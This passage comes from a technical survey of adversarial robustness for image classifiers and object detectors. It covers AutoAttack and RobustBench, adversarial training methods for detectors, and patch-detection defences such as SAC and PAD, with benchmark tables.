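Choosing the right loss also defeated a defence that had looked sound. *The Odds are Odd* rejects images whose class scores shift too much under random noise. Ordinary PGD produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation produce images close to the boundary between two labels. The defence catches both. Tramèr and colleagues took a normal image x* of another class and made the attacked image x′ copy its raw class scores z:

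minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

The defence then treated x′ as an ordinary picture. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from these cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. This makes it hard to compare many defences.

### A fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a strong standard test with no settings for the tester to choose. It runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and check at set points whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss. If not, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far. Another attack looks for the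 smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed when gradients are misleading.

One of the PGD versions uses a new loss, because the usual one can fail for a trivial reason. Take a classifier with raw scores of 10 for the correct label and 6 and 2 for two others. It gives the correct label a probability of about 98%. Multiply all the scores by 100 and its decisions stay exactly the same, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein divide one difference between scores by another:

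DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −0.5 after it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

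*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard on it. The organisers evaluate every model themselves, using the same threat model and the same attacks. To keep a fixed test meaningful, they exclude models with zero gradients, random behaviour, or an optimisation loop that runs each time the model classifies an image. These features most often make standard attacks fail without making the model safer. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also exclude any defence that uses these features effectively.

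Even with these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. It lowered the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All model from the claimed 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking, so the organisers reran Square Attack from 30 starting points and lowered the accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 percentage points. The leaderboard also accepts custom attacks from outsiders and records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

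### Progress on the leaderboard

The table shows the best CIFAR-10 model published by the end of each year, for an attack budget of 8/255. The 2018 figure comes from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The rest come from RobustBench's Model Zoo, a collection of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. The numbers after "WideResNet" give the network's depth and width.

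| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | no improvement | – | 66.56% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

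Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by about 8 in the next four. The test has proved fairly reliable, so the progress is real, but it is slow given that the images are tiny and there are only ten labels. The best model mislabels about 6% of unaltered images, and an attacker can make it mislabel another 20% with barely visible changes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting. Bunzel lists a different leader, a 2024 model called MeanSparse, at 75.28%, while the Model Zoo lists the same model at 73.10%. The most likely explanation is that Bunzel used the AutoAttack result and the Model Zoo used the lowest accuracy on record, in which case AutoAttack overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by about two percentage points.

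ImageNet is harder because it has larger photographs and a thousand labels, and attackers on the leaderboard get only half the budget, 4/255. The leaderboard had six ImageNet entries at this budget in 2021. Bunzel counted 30 in 2026, the earliest from 2019, with an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. That average includes both old and new models, so the best are well above it.

### Objections from 2026

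Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, object that the top entries differ in network, training length and data, so a better score need not come from a better defence. In the Model Zoo, for example, one 2020 training method reached 65.87% with extra training images and 57.14% without them, on a network of the same size. Leading models now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and Pan and Yao warn that sets this large may blur the line between training and test images and inflate scores.

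Pan and Yao retrained over twenty methods on one small network, ResNet-18, for the same number of passes through CIFAR-10 and with no outside data. Most were fast versions of adversarial training, which compute each training example in one gradient step instead of many. Under AutoAttack, at least ten methods scored between 48.5% and 50.5%. Standard adversarial training scored 44.33%, or 50.49% when Pan and Yao also averaged the network's weights over the course of training. This routine adjustment raised the score by more than the differences between most of the competing methods. The best fast methods came within about half a point of the top score in roughly 40% of the training time.

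This is a strong objection to using the leaderboard to decide which idea improved robustness, but a weaker objection to the models themselves. A network that withstands attacks because it is bigger and was trained on more data still withstands them, provided that the synthetic images have not biased the test.

Bunzel complains that papers report a robust model's accuracy on clean images but rarely give an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. He examined 186 robust models and found that the CIFAR-10 models trail the best undefended classifier by 12.01 points on average, and the ImageNet models by 17.88. Those figures overstate the accuracy lost to the defence, because the best undefended classifiers also have better architectures. The gaps shrink to 7.59 and 8.52 points when the robust models are compared with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The ImageNet figure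 is more reliable because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for all 30 ImageNet models, but for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 models. The loss has fallen over time, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best undefended classifier by 5.85 points.

### Why detectors are harder to test

AutoAttack does not work on object detectors without modification. The RobustBench leaderboard covers image classification with small changes spread over the whole image, and Croce and colleagues mention patches and other tasks only as possible extensions.

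AutoAttack also depends on a yes-or-no outcome. Once one attack changes an image's label, AutoAttack counts the image as misclassified and skips the remaining attacks on it. In a street scene with ten pedestrians, one attack may hide four of them and another may add six false cars, and neither clearly counts as a complete success. A defence may stop attacks from hiding objects but not from adding false ones. A tester also can't just keep the most damaging attack for each image and report the resulting mAP, because mAP ranks detections from the whole test set together.

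Choosing a loss is also harder, because an attack that hides an object has to defeat every candidate box around it. Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 has two candidate boxes around a pedestrian, both at 0.9. An attack that lowers the average confidence might bring one down to 0.1 and the other to 0.6. The average is then 0.35, below the threshold, but the detector still finds the pedestrian because one box is at 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in classifier defences, where the loss could improve without the attack succeeding. With a detector, this can happen even without a defence.

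Testing detectors as thoroughly as AutoAttack tests classifiers would also take a lot of computation. For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and sends the model 5,000 further queries. At the speed of Chow and colleagues' ten-step attack on YOLOv3 (0.37 seconds), the gradient steps alone would take about 70 seconds per image, or four days for the PASCAL VOC test set, and would cover only one type of failure. Adversarial training of detectors is also computationally demanding because it needs new attacks throughout training. An adaptive test of a patch defence has to optimise a new patch against each combination of detector and defence, over many photographs and simulated poses.

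## Training detectors to resist attacks, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training came through the classifier tests of 2018 better than any other approach, so it was the natural defence to try on detectors. For each batch of images, an attack searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the perturbed images:

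minimise over θ: E[ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers approximate it with a few gradient steps. A model trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack.

### When two losses disagree

A change to an image that raises a detector's classification loss can lower its localisation loss. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly would raise the classification loss by 3 and lower the localisation loss by 4. The total would fall by 1, so an attack that maximises the total loss darkens the pixel instead. This makes the box less accurate, but the detector then trains on an image that is easier to classify. If the two effects cancelled out, the attack would not change the pixel.

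Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, built a training method around this conflict. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write its inner objective as

maximise Σᵢ max{ l_cls(i), l_loc(i) } over δ

For each object, the attack uses only the larger of the classification and localisation losses. For example, a pedestrian with a classification loss of 2.0 and a localisation loss of 0.5 contributes only the classification loss, so the localisation gradient can't cancel the classification gradient.

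Class-wise adversarial training, introduced in 2021, addresses a different imbalance, between the object classes in an image. In a photograph of nine cars and one cyclist, the cars contribute most of the summed loss, so an attack can raise it with little effect on the cyclist's detection. The class-wise method weights each object by the inverse of the number of objects of its class in the image. Each car gets a weight of 1/9 and the cyclist a weight of 1, so the two classes count equally.

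RobustDet (2022) changed the network as well. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters to every image, but clean and attacked images produce conflicting updates to those filters during training, which lowers accuracy on clean images. RobustDet adds a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked, and uses its output to adapt the filters to each image. The results looked excellent, with 41.5% AP50 (AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5) under a classification attack and almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

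### Smaller steps, different results

Li and colleagues retested all three methods on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8. Earlier evaluations had used PGD with a step as large as the budget. Starting from a clean image, such an attack can change a pixel value only by −8, 0 or 8. Li and colleagues instead ran 20 steps of 2. The table gives AP50 in per cent for clean images and for images on which the attack raised the classification loss.

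| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| Class-wise | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |

Li and colleagues tested RobustDet using its released code and weights, changing only the attack's step size. Its score fell from the claimed 41.5% to 0.7%, below the undefended detector's. They found that RobustDet's discriminator recognised large perturbations but could miss an attack made in several small steps.

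The other two methods work, but hardly better than plain adversarial training on the summed loss. Handling the conflict between the losses separately gained nothing here, though the conflict may be real, and class-wise weighting gained at most 0.3 points. All three versions of adversarial training lowered clean AP50 by about 20 points.

Even these scores may be too high, because a better attack could lower them. Li and colleagues attacked the classification loss, the localisation loss and a class-weighted sum of both, but did not run AutoAttack.

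### Robustness from the backbone

A detector's backbone usually learns first to classify the million or so photographs in ImageNet, and the whole detector then trains on a much smaller detection dataset. Earlier defences used a backbone trained only on clean ImageNet images and began adversarial training at the second stage, with 16,551 images in the case of VOC. Li and colleagues suspected that this adversarial training started too late and used too little data, so they started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

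With that backbone, plain adversarial training gave Faster R-CNN an AP50 of 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% under the classification attack, up from 58.5% and 19.0%. SSD gained less, reaching 58.2% and 25.2%.

The second stage, detection training, can easily undo the benefit. When the backbone trained at the detector's full learning rate with the AdamW optimiser, the score under attack was only 21.2%. It was 32.2% at a tenth of that rate and still 30.0% with the backbone frozen. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from ImageNet training, and detection training mainly has to preserve it.

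Li and colleagues then compared detector designs on COCO with a budget of 4. All three detectors in the table had robust backbones. FCOS is a one-stage detector, DN-DETR is a transformer detector, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the size of ResNet-50. Each cell gives clean AP50, then AP50 under the classification attack.

| Detector | ResNet-50 backbone | ConvNeXt-T backbone |
|---|---|---|
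| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Changing the backbone raised the score under attack by 4 to 7 points, while the three detector designs differed by at most 2.5 points on the same backbone. Two backbones are a small sample, and ConvNeXt-T also does better on clean images. But transfer attacks also suggested that the backbone mattered more than the design, since perturbations transferred more easily between different detectors with the same backbone than between versions of one detector with different backbones.

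Clean accuracy remains a problem. Faster R-CNN with standard training has a clean AP50 of 62.2% on COCO, 13 points higher than the ResNet-50 version trained to resist attacks.

Computation is less of an obstacle than it was. Li and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, in which each backward pass supplies gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. This took about as long as standard training, while full PGD training took 20 times as long for comparable robustness. The backbone still has to be adversarially trained on ImageNet, but several such backbones are free to download.

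### Training on patches

Training a detector to resist faint changes across the whole image does not necessarily help it resist patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to defend against both patches and printed clothing with a single method, starting from the same kind of robust backbone.

During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. The patch's position varies around the middle of the object's box, because a patch in a fixed position would give away where the box is. On a box 100 pixels square, the patch is 40 pixels wide. PBCAT divides it into 64 small squares, measures the average size of the loss gradient in each, and keeps the 32 squares where the gradient is largest. Pixel values in those squares may change by up to 64. A second perturbation covers the whole image and changes no value by more than 4:

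δ = δ_patch ⊙ M + δ_global

The mask M marks the chosen squares. Picking them by gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. Earlier patch training for classifiers tried many positions, which would take too long for images with many objects.

The global perturbation helps because adversarial clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does. Enlarging the training patches didn't work. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch width in one version, AP50 against adversarial clothing fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that large patches cover too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains.

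Each test attack was optimised directly against the trained detector. This counts as an adaptive attack because the defence consists only of the detector's weights, and the attacker has all of them. AdvPatch is Thys and colleagues' patch, AdvTexture is Hu and colleagues' repeating cloth pattern, and AdvCaT is a later camouflage texture. The scores are Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
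|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, robust backbone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and global perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues report 63.3% for the full method against AdvTexture in their ablation study. Training on square patches alone left the detector no safer from patches than standard training did. Ordinary adversarial training helped against all three attacks even though it used no patches. PBCAT's training images contained no clothing patterns, so its scores against the two textures are evidence of resistance to unseen attacks.

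PBCAT's gains vary a lot between detectors. Under AdvPatch, FCOS scored 58.0% with PBCAT, 53.9% with standard training and 29.9% with ordinary adversarial training. PBCAT therefore added only about four points of protection over standard training, and most of its 28-point lead over ordinary adversarial training is due to how badly that method did. Against AdvTexture, PBCAT raised FCOS's score from 0.0% with standard training to 55.1%. DN-DETR instead gained more against AdvPatch, where PBCAT raised its score from 2.4% to 56.3%, than against AdvTexture, where it reached only 16.8%.

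The Inria pedestrian photographs are too easy a test to show how much PBCAT reduces clean accuracy. AP50 on them fell only from 96.2% to 95.4% with PBCAT, and by just 0.3 points with ordinary adversarial training, which had reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 13 points across COCO's 80 classes in the backbone study. The physical evidence is also limited, consisting of four videos of people in adversarial clothes supplied by the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. PBCAT detected the wearers in most frames, but clothes designed to defeat it might evade detection more often.

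### Learning from an untouched copy

In *KDAT*, Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025) aim to preserve a detector's speed and its accuracy on clean images. They make two copies of a trained detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives clean images. The student receives both clean and patched versions and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs and internal features as well as the correct boxes. When comparing features on a patched image, they give the teacher a version with a black patch in the same place, so that the student learns to ignore the patch instead of guessing what lies behind it.

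The training needed only 200 COCO images. After DETR was trained on one type of patch, its clean mAP rose from 58.9% to 61.3% and its mAP on patched images rose from 35.2% to 50.1%. On a patch type it had not trained on, mAP rose from 31.0% to 43.5%. Faster R-CNN improved from 56.8% to 78.8% on photographs of shop products with printed patches, though the test included only 30 attacked photographs and clean mAP fell by about a point. The student model has the same structure as the original detector, so it runs at the same speed.

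These results depend heavily on the choice of test images. For COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues kept only patched images that had fooled the original detector, so that detector was guaranteed to do badly. Almost any change to its weights could make some of those patches fail.

KDAT did less well in an adaptive test, which optimised a new patch for each of 100 images and counted the iterations needed to fool the detector. Among successful patches, KDAT raised the average from 325 to 351 iterations for Faster R-CNN (8%) and from 384 to 426 for DETR (11%). KDAT may be useful against downloaded patches, but an attacker with access to the trained detector has only slightly more work to do.

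### One attack or several

In February 2026 Winter and colleagues examined which attacks are most useful for training robust detectors. They fine-tuned COCO-pretrained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC images altered by existing attacks. EBAD makes detectors mislabel objects, while OSFD can cause any kind of error. When a training set combined attacks, each one altered different images.

The table gives mAP in per cent. EBAD has a perturbation budget of 50 here, large enough for the perturbations to be plainly visible. For each detector, the OSFD column uses perturbations generated on the same type of detector.

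| Fine-tuned on | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, EBAD | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, EBAD | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 79.3 | 24.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 30.2 | 3.6 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 65.8 |

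Training on either attack alone left weaknesses that training on the other covered, and training on a mixture of the two came close to the better single-attack score against every attack tested. The mixture lowered YOLOv3's score on clean images by 2.8 points, a smaller drop than from training on EBAD alone. When only a quarter of the training images carried perturbations from CAA, the context-aware attack, and the rest were clean, YOLOv3 recovered 2 points of clean mAP, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

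In the clean-image row, which serves as a control, fine-tuning on ordinary VOC photographs raised YOLOv3's score against a fainter version of EBAD, with a budget of 10, from 22.0% to 48.7%. Some of the apparent robustness here therefore comes only from the model's familiarity with the dataset.

Winter and colleagues tested the detectors on the same attacks they had used to make the training images, and nothing in the scores suggests that they recomputed the attacks against the new weights. The YOLOv3 trained on strong EBAD images scored higher on photographs with fainter EBAD perturbations (70.0%) than on clean ones (68.7%), which should not happen with an attack computed against that detector. The detector trained on the mixture also scored 69.6% against strong CAA perturbations, which it had not trained on, but CAA is another mislabelling attack. The experiment gives good reason to mix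 attacks in training, but does not measure what an adaptive attacker could do. On the same VOC test images, Li, Chen and Hu's white-box attack had reduced their best Faster R-CNN to 32.2%, though the attacks and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A detector could also resist small perturbations because of how its layers work, whatever attacks it has trained on. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt SSD so that most of the network satisfies a Lipschitz condition:

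‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

The constant K limits how far the output can move for a given change to the input. If K = 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can move the output by at most 0.5. The constants of successive layers multiply, so two layers with constants 2 and 3 give a limit of 6. A deep network with no restrictions can therefore have a very large limit.

For a linear or convolutional layer, K is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, meaning the most it can stretch any input. Merely capping that value lets the smaller ones shrink, and gradients fade as they pass through the layers. Lébé and colleagues instead push all the singular values towards 1 by repeating the update

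M ← 1.5 M − 0.5 M MᵀM

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function and most of the pooling functions with ones that preserve the size of the gradient. The part that predicts box coordinates is unrestricted, and LipSSD does not prove that its final detections are robust.

On VOC, with an L2 budget of 3, TOG's hiding attack cut ordinary SSD's mAP from 78.7% to 2.2%. LipSSD scored 37.4% under the same attack, but only 56.6% on clean images. A looser version, SLipSSD, scored 19.5% under attack and 65.1% on clean images. Users can adjust this trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy with one training setting.

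On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, SLipSSD and ordinary SSD both scored 80.0% on clean images. Under the hiding attack, SLipSSD scored 76.3% and SSD 32.7%. However, the attack budget was very small. Spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 colour image, an L2 change of 1 alters each value by about 0.14 on the 0-to-255 scale. The VOC budget of 3, on 300 × 300 images, is about 1.5 per value, still far below the 8 in Li, Chen and Hu's tests.

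Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, at a VOC budget of 5. The combination scored 2.9 points lower than SSD trained the same way on clean images, and 3.6 points lower under the classification attack used in training. It scored higher under all four attacks not used in training, by 15.3 points for mislabelling but only 1.6 for hiding. Resistance to unseen attacks is the best argument for the method, but the evidence so far comes mostly from mislabelling.

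LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as ordinary SSD but runs just as fast. A greater drawback is that its restricted layers cannot start from existing pre-trained weights, so it cannot use the robust backbones that helped other detectors most. The method does not yet work for transformers because nobody has a satisfactory way to limit their attention layers.

### When there are few images

A single street camera may provide only a few hundred labelled images for training. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used 780 training images from one such camera to try to protect a YOLOv3 car detector from patches on car roofs. They report that adversarial fine-tuning was "highly unstable" and gave bad results in every setting, but they publish no figures for it. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues had managed with 200 images, so a small dataset need not rule out training on attacks. However,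 they used ready-made patches and a teacher model to stabilise the training. In their comparison, plain adversarial training cut Faster R-CNN's clean mAP from 48.3% to 35.1%.

ARMOR trains detectors without optimised attacks. It blackens everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves, and pastes a square of random noise on each car. Training only on these images teaches the detector to treat any region that isn't black as a car, so ARMOR starts with ordinary fine-tuning and ends by training on a mixture of masked and normal images.

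Wang and colleagues measure the average confidence that the detector assigns to real cars. Without a patch, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.96 and ARMOR 0.92. With a patch optimised against each defended detector, confidence fell to 0.14 with fine-tuning and 0.62 with ARMOR. Most of the gain came from blackening the background, which raised confidence from 0.25 to 0.59 when added to the random patches. AP would have shown almost none of the drop, since the fine-tuned detector still had an AP of 0.95 under the patch that cut its confidence to 0.14.

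Wang and colleagues first started their attack from a patch designed for the undefended model. When they started from random noise instead, ARMOR's average confidence fell to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. In tests on real cars with printed patches made for the undefended model, ARMOR's confidence averaged 0.75 and the fine-tuned detector's averaged 0.38.

On motion-blurred images with no patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.95. This weakness had not shown up in the ordinary clean test. Masking the background may have removed clues that a detector needs when the car is hard to make out.

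## Finding and removing adversarial patches, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training changes a detector's weights, which isn't an option for a company that bought its detector as a finished product. Other defences leave the detector unchanged and check its input for patches. Some erase the suspected patch and give the detector the repaired image, while others only raise an alarm. Each relies on a property that patches have and ordinary scenes mostly lack, so an attacker who knows the property can try to design a patch without it. Most published results come from the developers of a defence or of a competing one, and broad independent comparisons appeared only in 2025 and 2026.

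### Sharp edges and busy textures

Early patches looked like coloured noise, with large jumps in brightness from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS), used those jumps to find the patch and weaken it. They measure the size of the jump at each pixel, rescale it to a value g(x) between 0 and 1, and darken the image accordingly:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

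They do this only in blocks 15 pixels wide where g averages more than 0.1, so that the rest of the picture is left unchanged. At their strongest setting, λ = 2.3, a pixel of value 200 with g = 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an ImageNet classifier. A patch covering 2% of the image cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy by 4.6 points because it also darkens real detail such as foliage and lettering. They also ran an adaptive attack using Athalye and colleagues' substitute gradient method. It succeeded on 18% of images with LGS and 88% without it. That attack had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error.

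An attacker can get past LGS with a smoother patch, which is what Thys and colleagues' smoothness penalty encourages.

Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in a region are, whether or not the edges are sharp:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. A plain grey region has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) uses high entropy to locate patches. According to *SpaNN* (2025), a later paper on detecting several patches at once, Jedi computes an entropy map of the image and discards everything below a threshold derived from clean images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, then turns the remaining fragments into a complete mask, and Jedi paints over the masked area.

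Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers from up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS. They also claim that it detects adaptive, realistic-looking patches that evade other defences. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) combined entropy with edge detection and report an IoU of over 88% on patched images from parts of two datasets. However, the detector may still fail even when the mask is well placed.

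Patches with large areas of flat colour have lower entropy, and a busy background such as a hedge or a crowd makes any patch harder to pick out. When Jedi mistakes part of the scene for a patch, it paints over it. The alarm version in *SpaNN* reports an attack only if painting over the suspected area changes the model's output, which should prevent false alarms from most harmless textures.

### Learning what a patch looks like

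Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete* (SAC), trained a network to recognise patches instead of choosing an identifying property by hand. The network, called a segmenter, estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. They first trained it on 50,000 images containing square patches, 100 pixels wide, that they had optimised against the detector using PGD. In a second stage, they used PGD to create patches to fool the segmenter itself and trained it to find those as well. The second stage needs neither the detector nor object labels, because the training target is the patch's known location.

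At test time, SAC builds a rough mask from every pixel whose probability of belonging to a patch is above 0.5. An attacker may have kept parts of the patch out of this mask, so SAC completes the shape. It compares the mask with squares of several set sizes at every position in the image and counts the pixels on which the mask and each square disagree. If that count, divided by the area of the square, is at most γ, SAC adds the whole square to the final mask.

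Suppose the segmenter marks 7,000 of a patch's 10,000 pixels and another 500 outside it. Its mask differs from the patch by 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 pixels, or 0.35 of the patch's area. SAC first tries γ = 0.1, at which no square qualifies, and then 0.37, at which the true square does. It blackens the whole square and passes the image to the detector.

Liu and colleagues prove that the final mask covers the entire patch if the patch is a square of one of the listed sizes and the rough mask is within γ of the patch. They don't prove that the rough mask will be that close, so SAC is still an empirical defence.

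The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO images, each with one 100-pixel patch in a random place. The fixed attack targets only the detector.

| Defence | Clean | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

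LGS added only 1.5 points against an adaptive attacker. Most of SAC's robustness came from the second stage of training. Under the adaptive attack, the segmenter scored 18.7 without that stage and 40.5 with it. Shape completion added another 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues tried other ways to get gradients through the shape completion and reported the strongest attack they found, a more careful test than many defence papers include. But all of these patches were noise produced by PGD, like the ones in training. A knowledgeable attacker would use a patch unlike any the segmenter has seen. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained SAC on two kinds of patch and used it to sort attacked images from clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.828 on the combinations of attack and detector it had trained on and 0.037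 on others.

SAC rarely raises a false alarm. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.4%, and Liu and colleagues found no loss of mAP on clean images. A false alarm can still be serious because SAC blackens the flagged area, which would hide any pedestrian there.

Liu and colleagues tested SAC against physical attacks using APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there. For this test, they trained SAC's segmenter on other APRICOT photographs. SAC cut the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successful attacks to 3 in 138 photographs.

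NAPGuard (2024) learns to detect naturalistic patches from examples. It is designed to emphasise the features that make a patch adversarial over those that make it look natural. An attacker would again look for a kind of patch missing from the training set, and NAPGuard is likely to raise false alarms on real pictures, such as posters and printed shirts.

### Mismatch with the scene

In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a defence that needed no examples of patches. They reasoned that a patch has a different origin from the scene around it, so its content should be unrelated to the scene and its image quality may differ.

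To look for unrelated content, PAD slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between the window and each of its four neighbours:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often value a in one window pairs with value b in the other. The result is zero if the values in one window don't help predict those in the other. Jing and colleagues' argument therefore implies that a patch should score low, but their formulas treat high values as signs of a patch, and they don't explain why in the paper's main text. One possible reason is that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either window, so plain walls and sky also score near zero. If so, this half of PAD works partly as another entropy detector.

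To look for differences in quality, PAD resaves the image as a JPEG at various quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. An area previously saved at quality 60 changes least when resaved at about 60, while the rest of the photograph changes least at some other setting.

PAD rescales the two maps to the same range, averages them, and sets the lowest 80% of values to zero. It then removes isolated specks and fills small holes. It gets clean outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that divides an image into regions. PAD blackens every region that is more than half covered by the remaining map, and the detector runs on the result.

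Jing and colleagues tested PAD on the Inria pedestrian photographs. The table gives AP for YOLOv5s in per cent. DPatch is a square of noise in the corner of the image. The last column is the average result for six naturalistic patches.

| Defence | Clean | DPatch | Thys and colleagues' patch | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 37.8 | 28.5 | 34.8 |
| LGS | 96.0 | 91.4 | 18.2 | 43.2 |
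| SAC | 95.7 | 92.1 | 74.2 | 39.3 |
| Jedi | 96.7 | 90.7 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| PAD | 96.2 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 62.9 |

Every defence in the table handled noise well, but they differed on printable and naturalistic patches. LGS made the detector worse against Thys and colleagues' patch. When Jing and colleagues tested SAC with Faster R-CNN, its segmenter located about 1% or fewer of the patches for five of the six naturalistic designs. On APRICOT, PAD let 2.27% of attacks through without having trained on any of the photographs. Given how few photographs there are, that is as good as SAC's result.

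None of the attacks in the paper's main experiments took PAD into account. A digital attacker could save the patch at the same JPEG quality as the photograph. A single camera records both a printed patch and the scene around it, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the difference in quality. A pattern that continues the surrounding texture, as printed clothing can, might also reduce the mismatch in content.

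When PAD mistakes a harmless region for a patch, it blackens the whole region, which might be a person's entire coat. Clean AP barely changed on the Inria photographs, but they are an easy test because detectors find nearly everyone in them.

### Unusual activations and models of clean images

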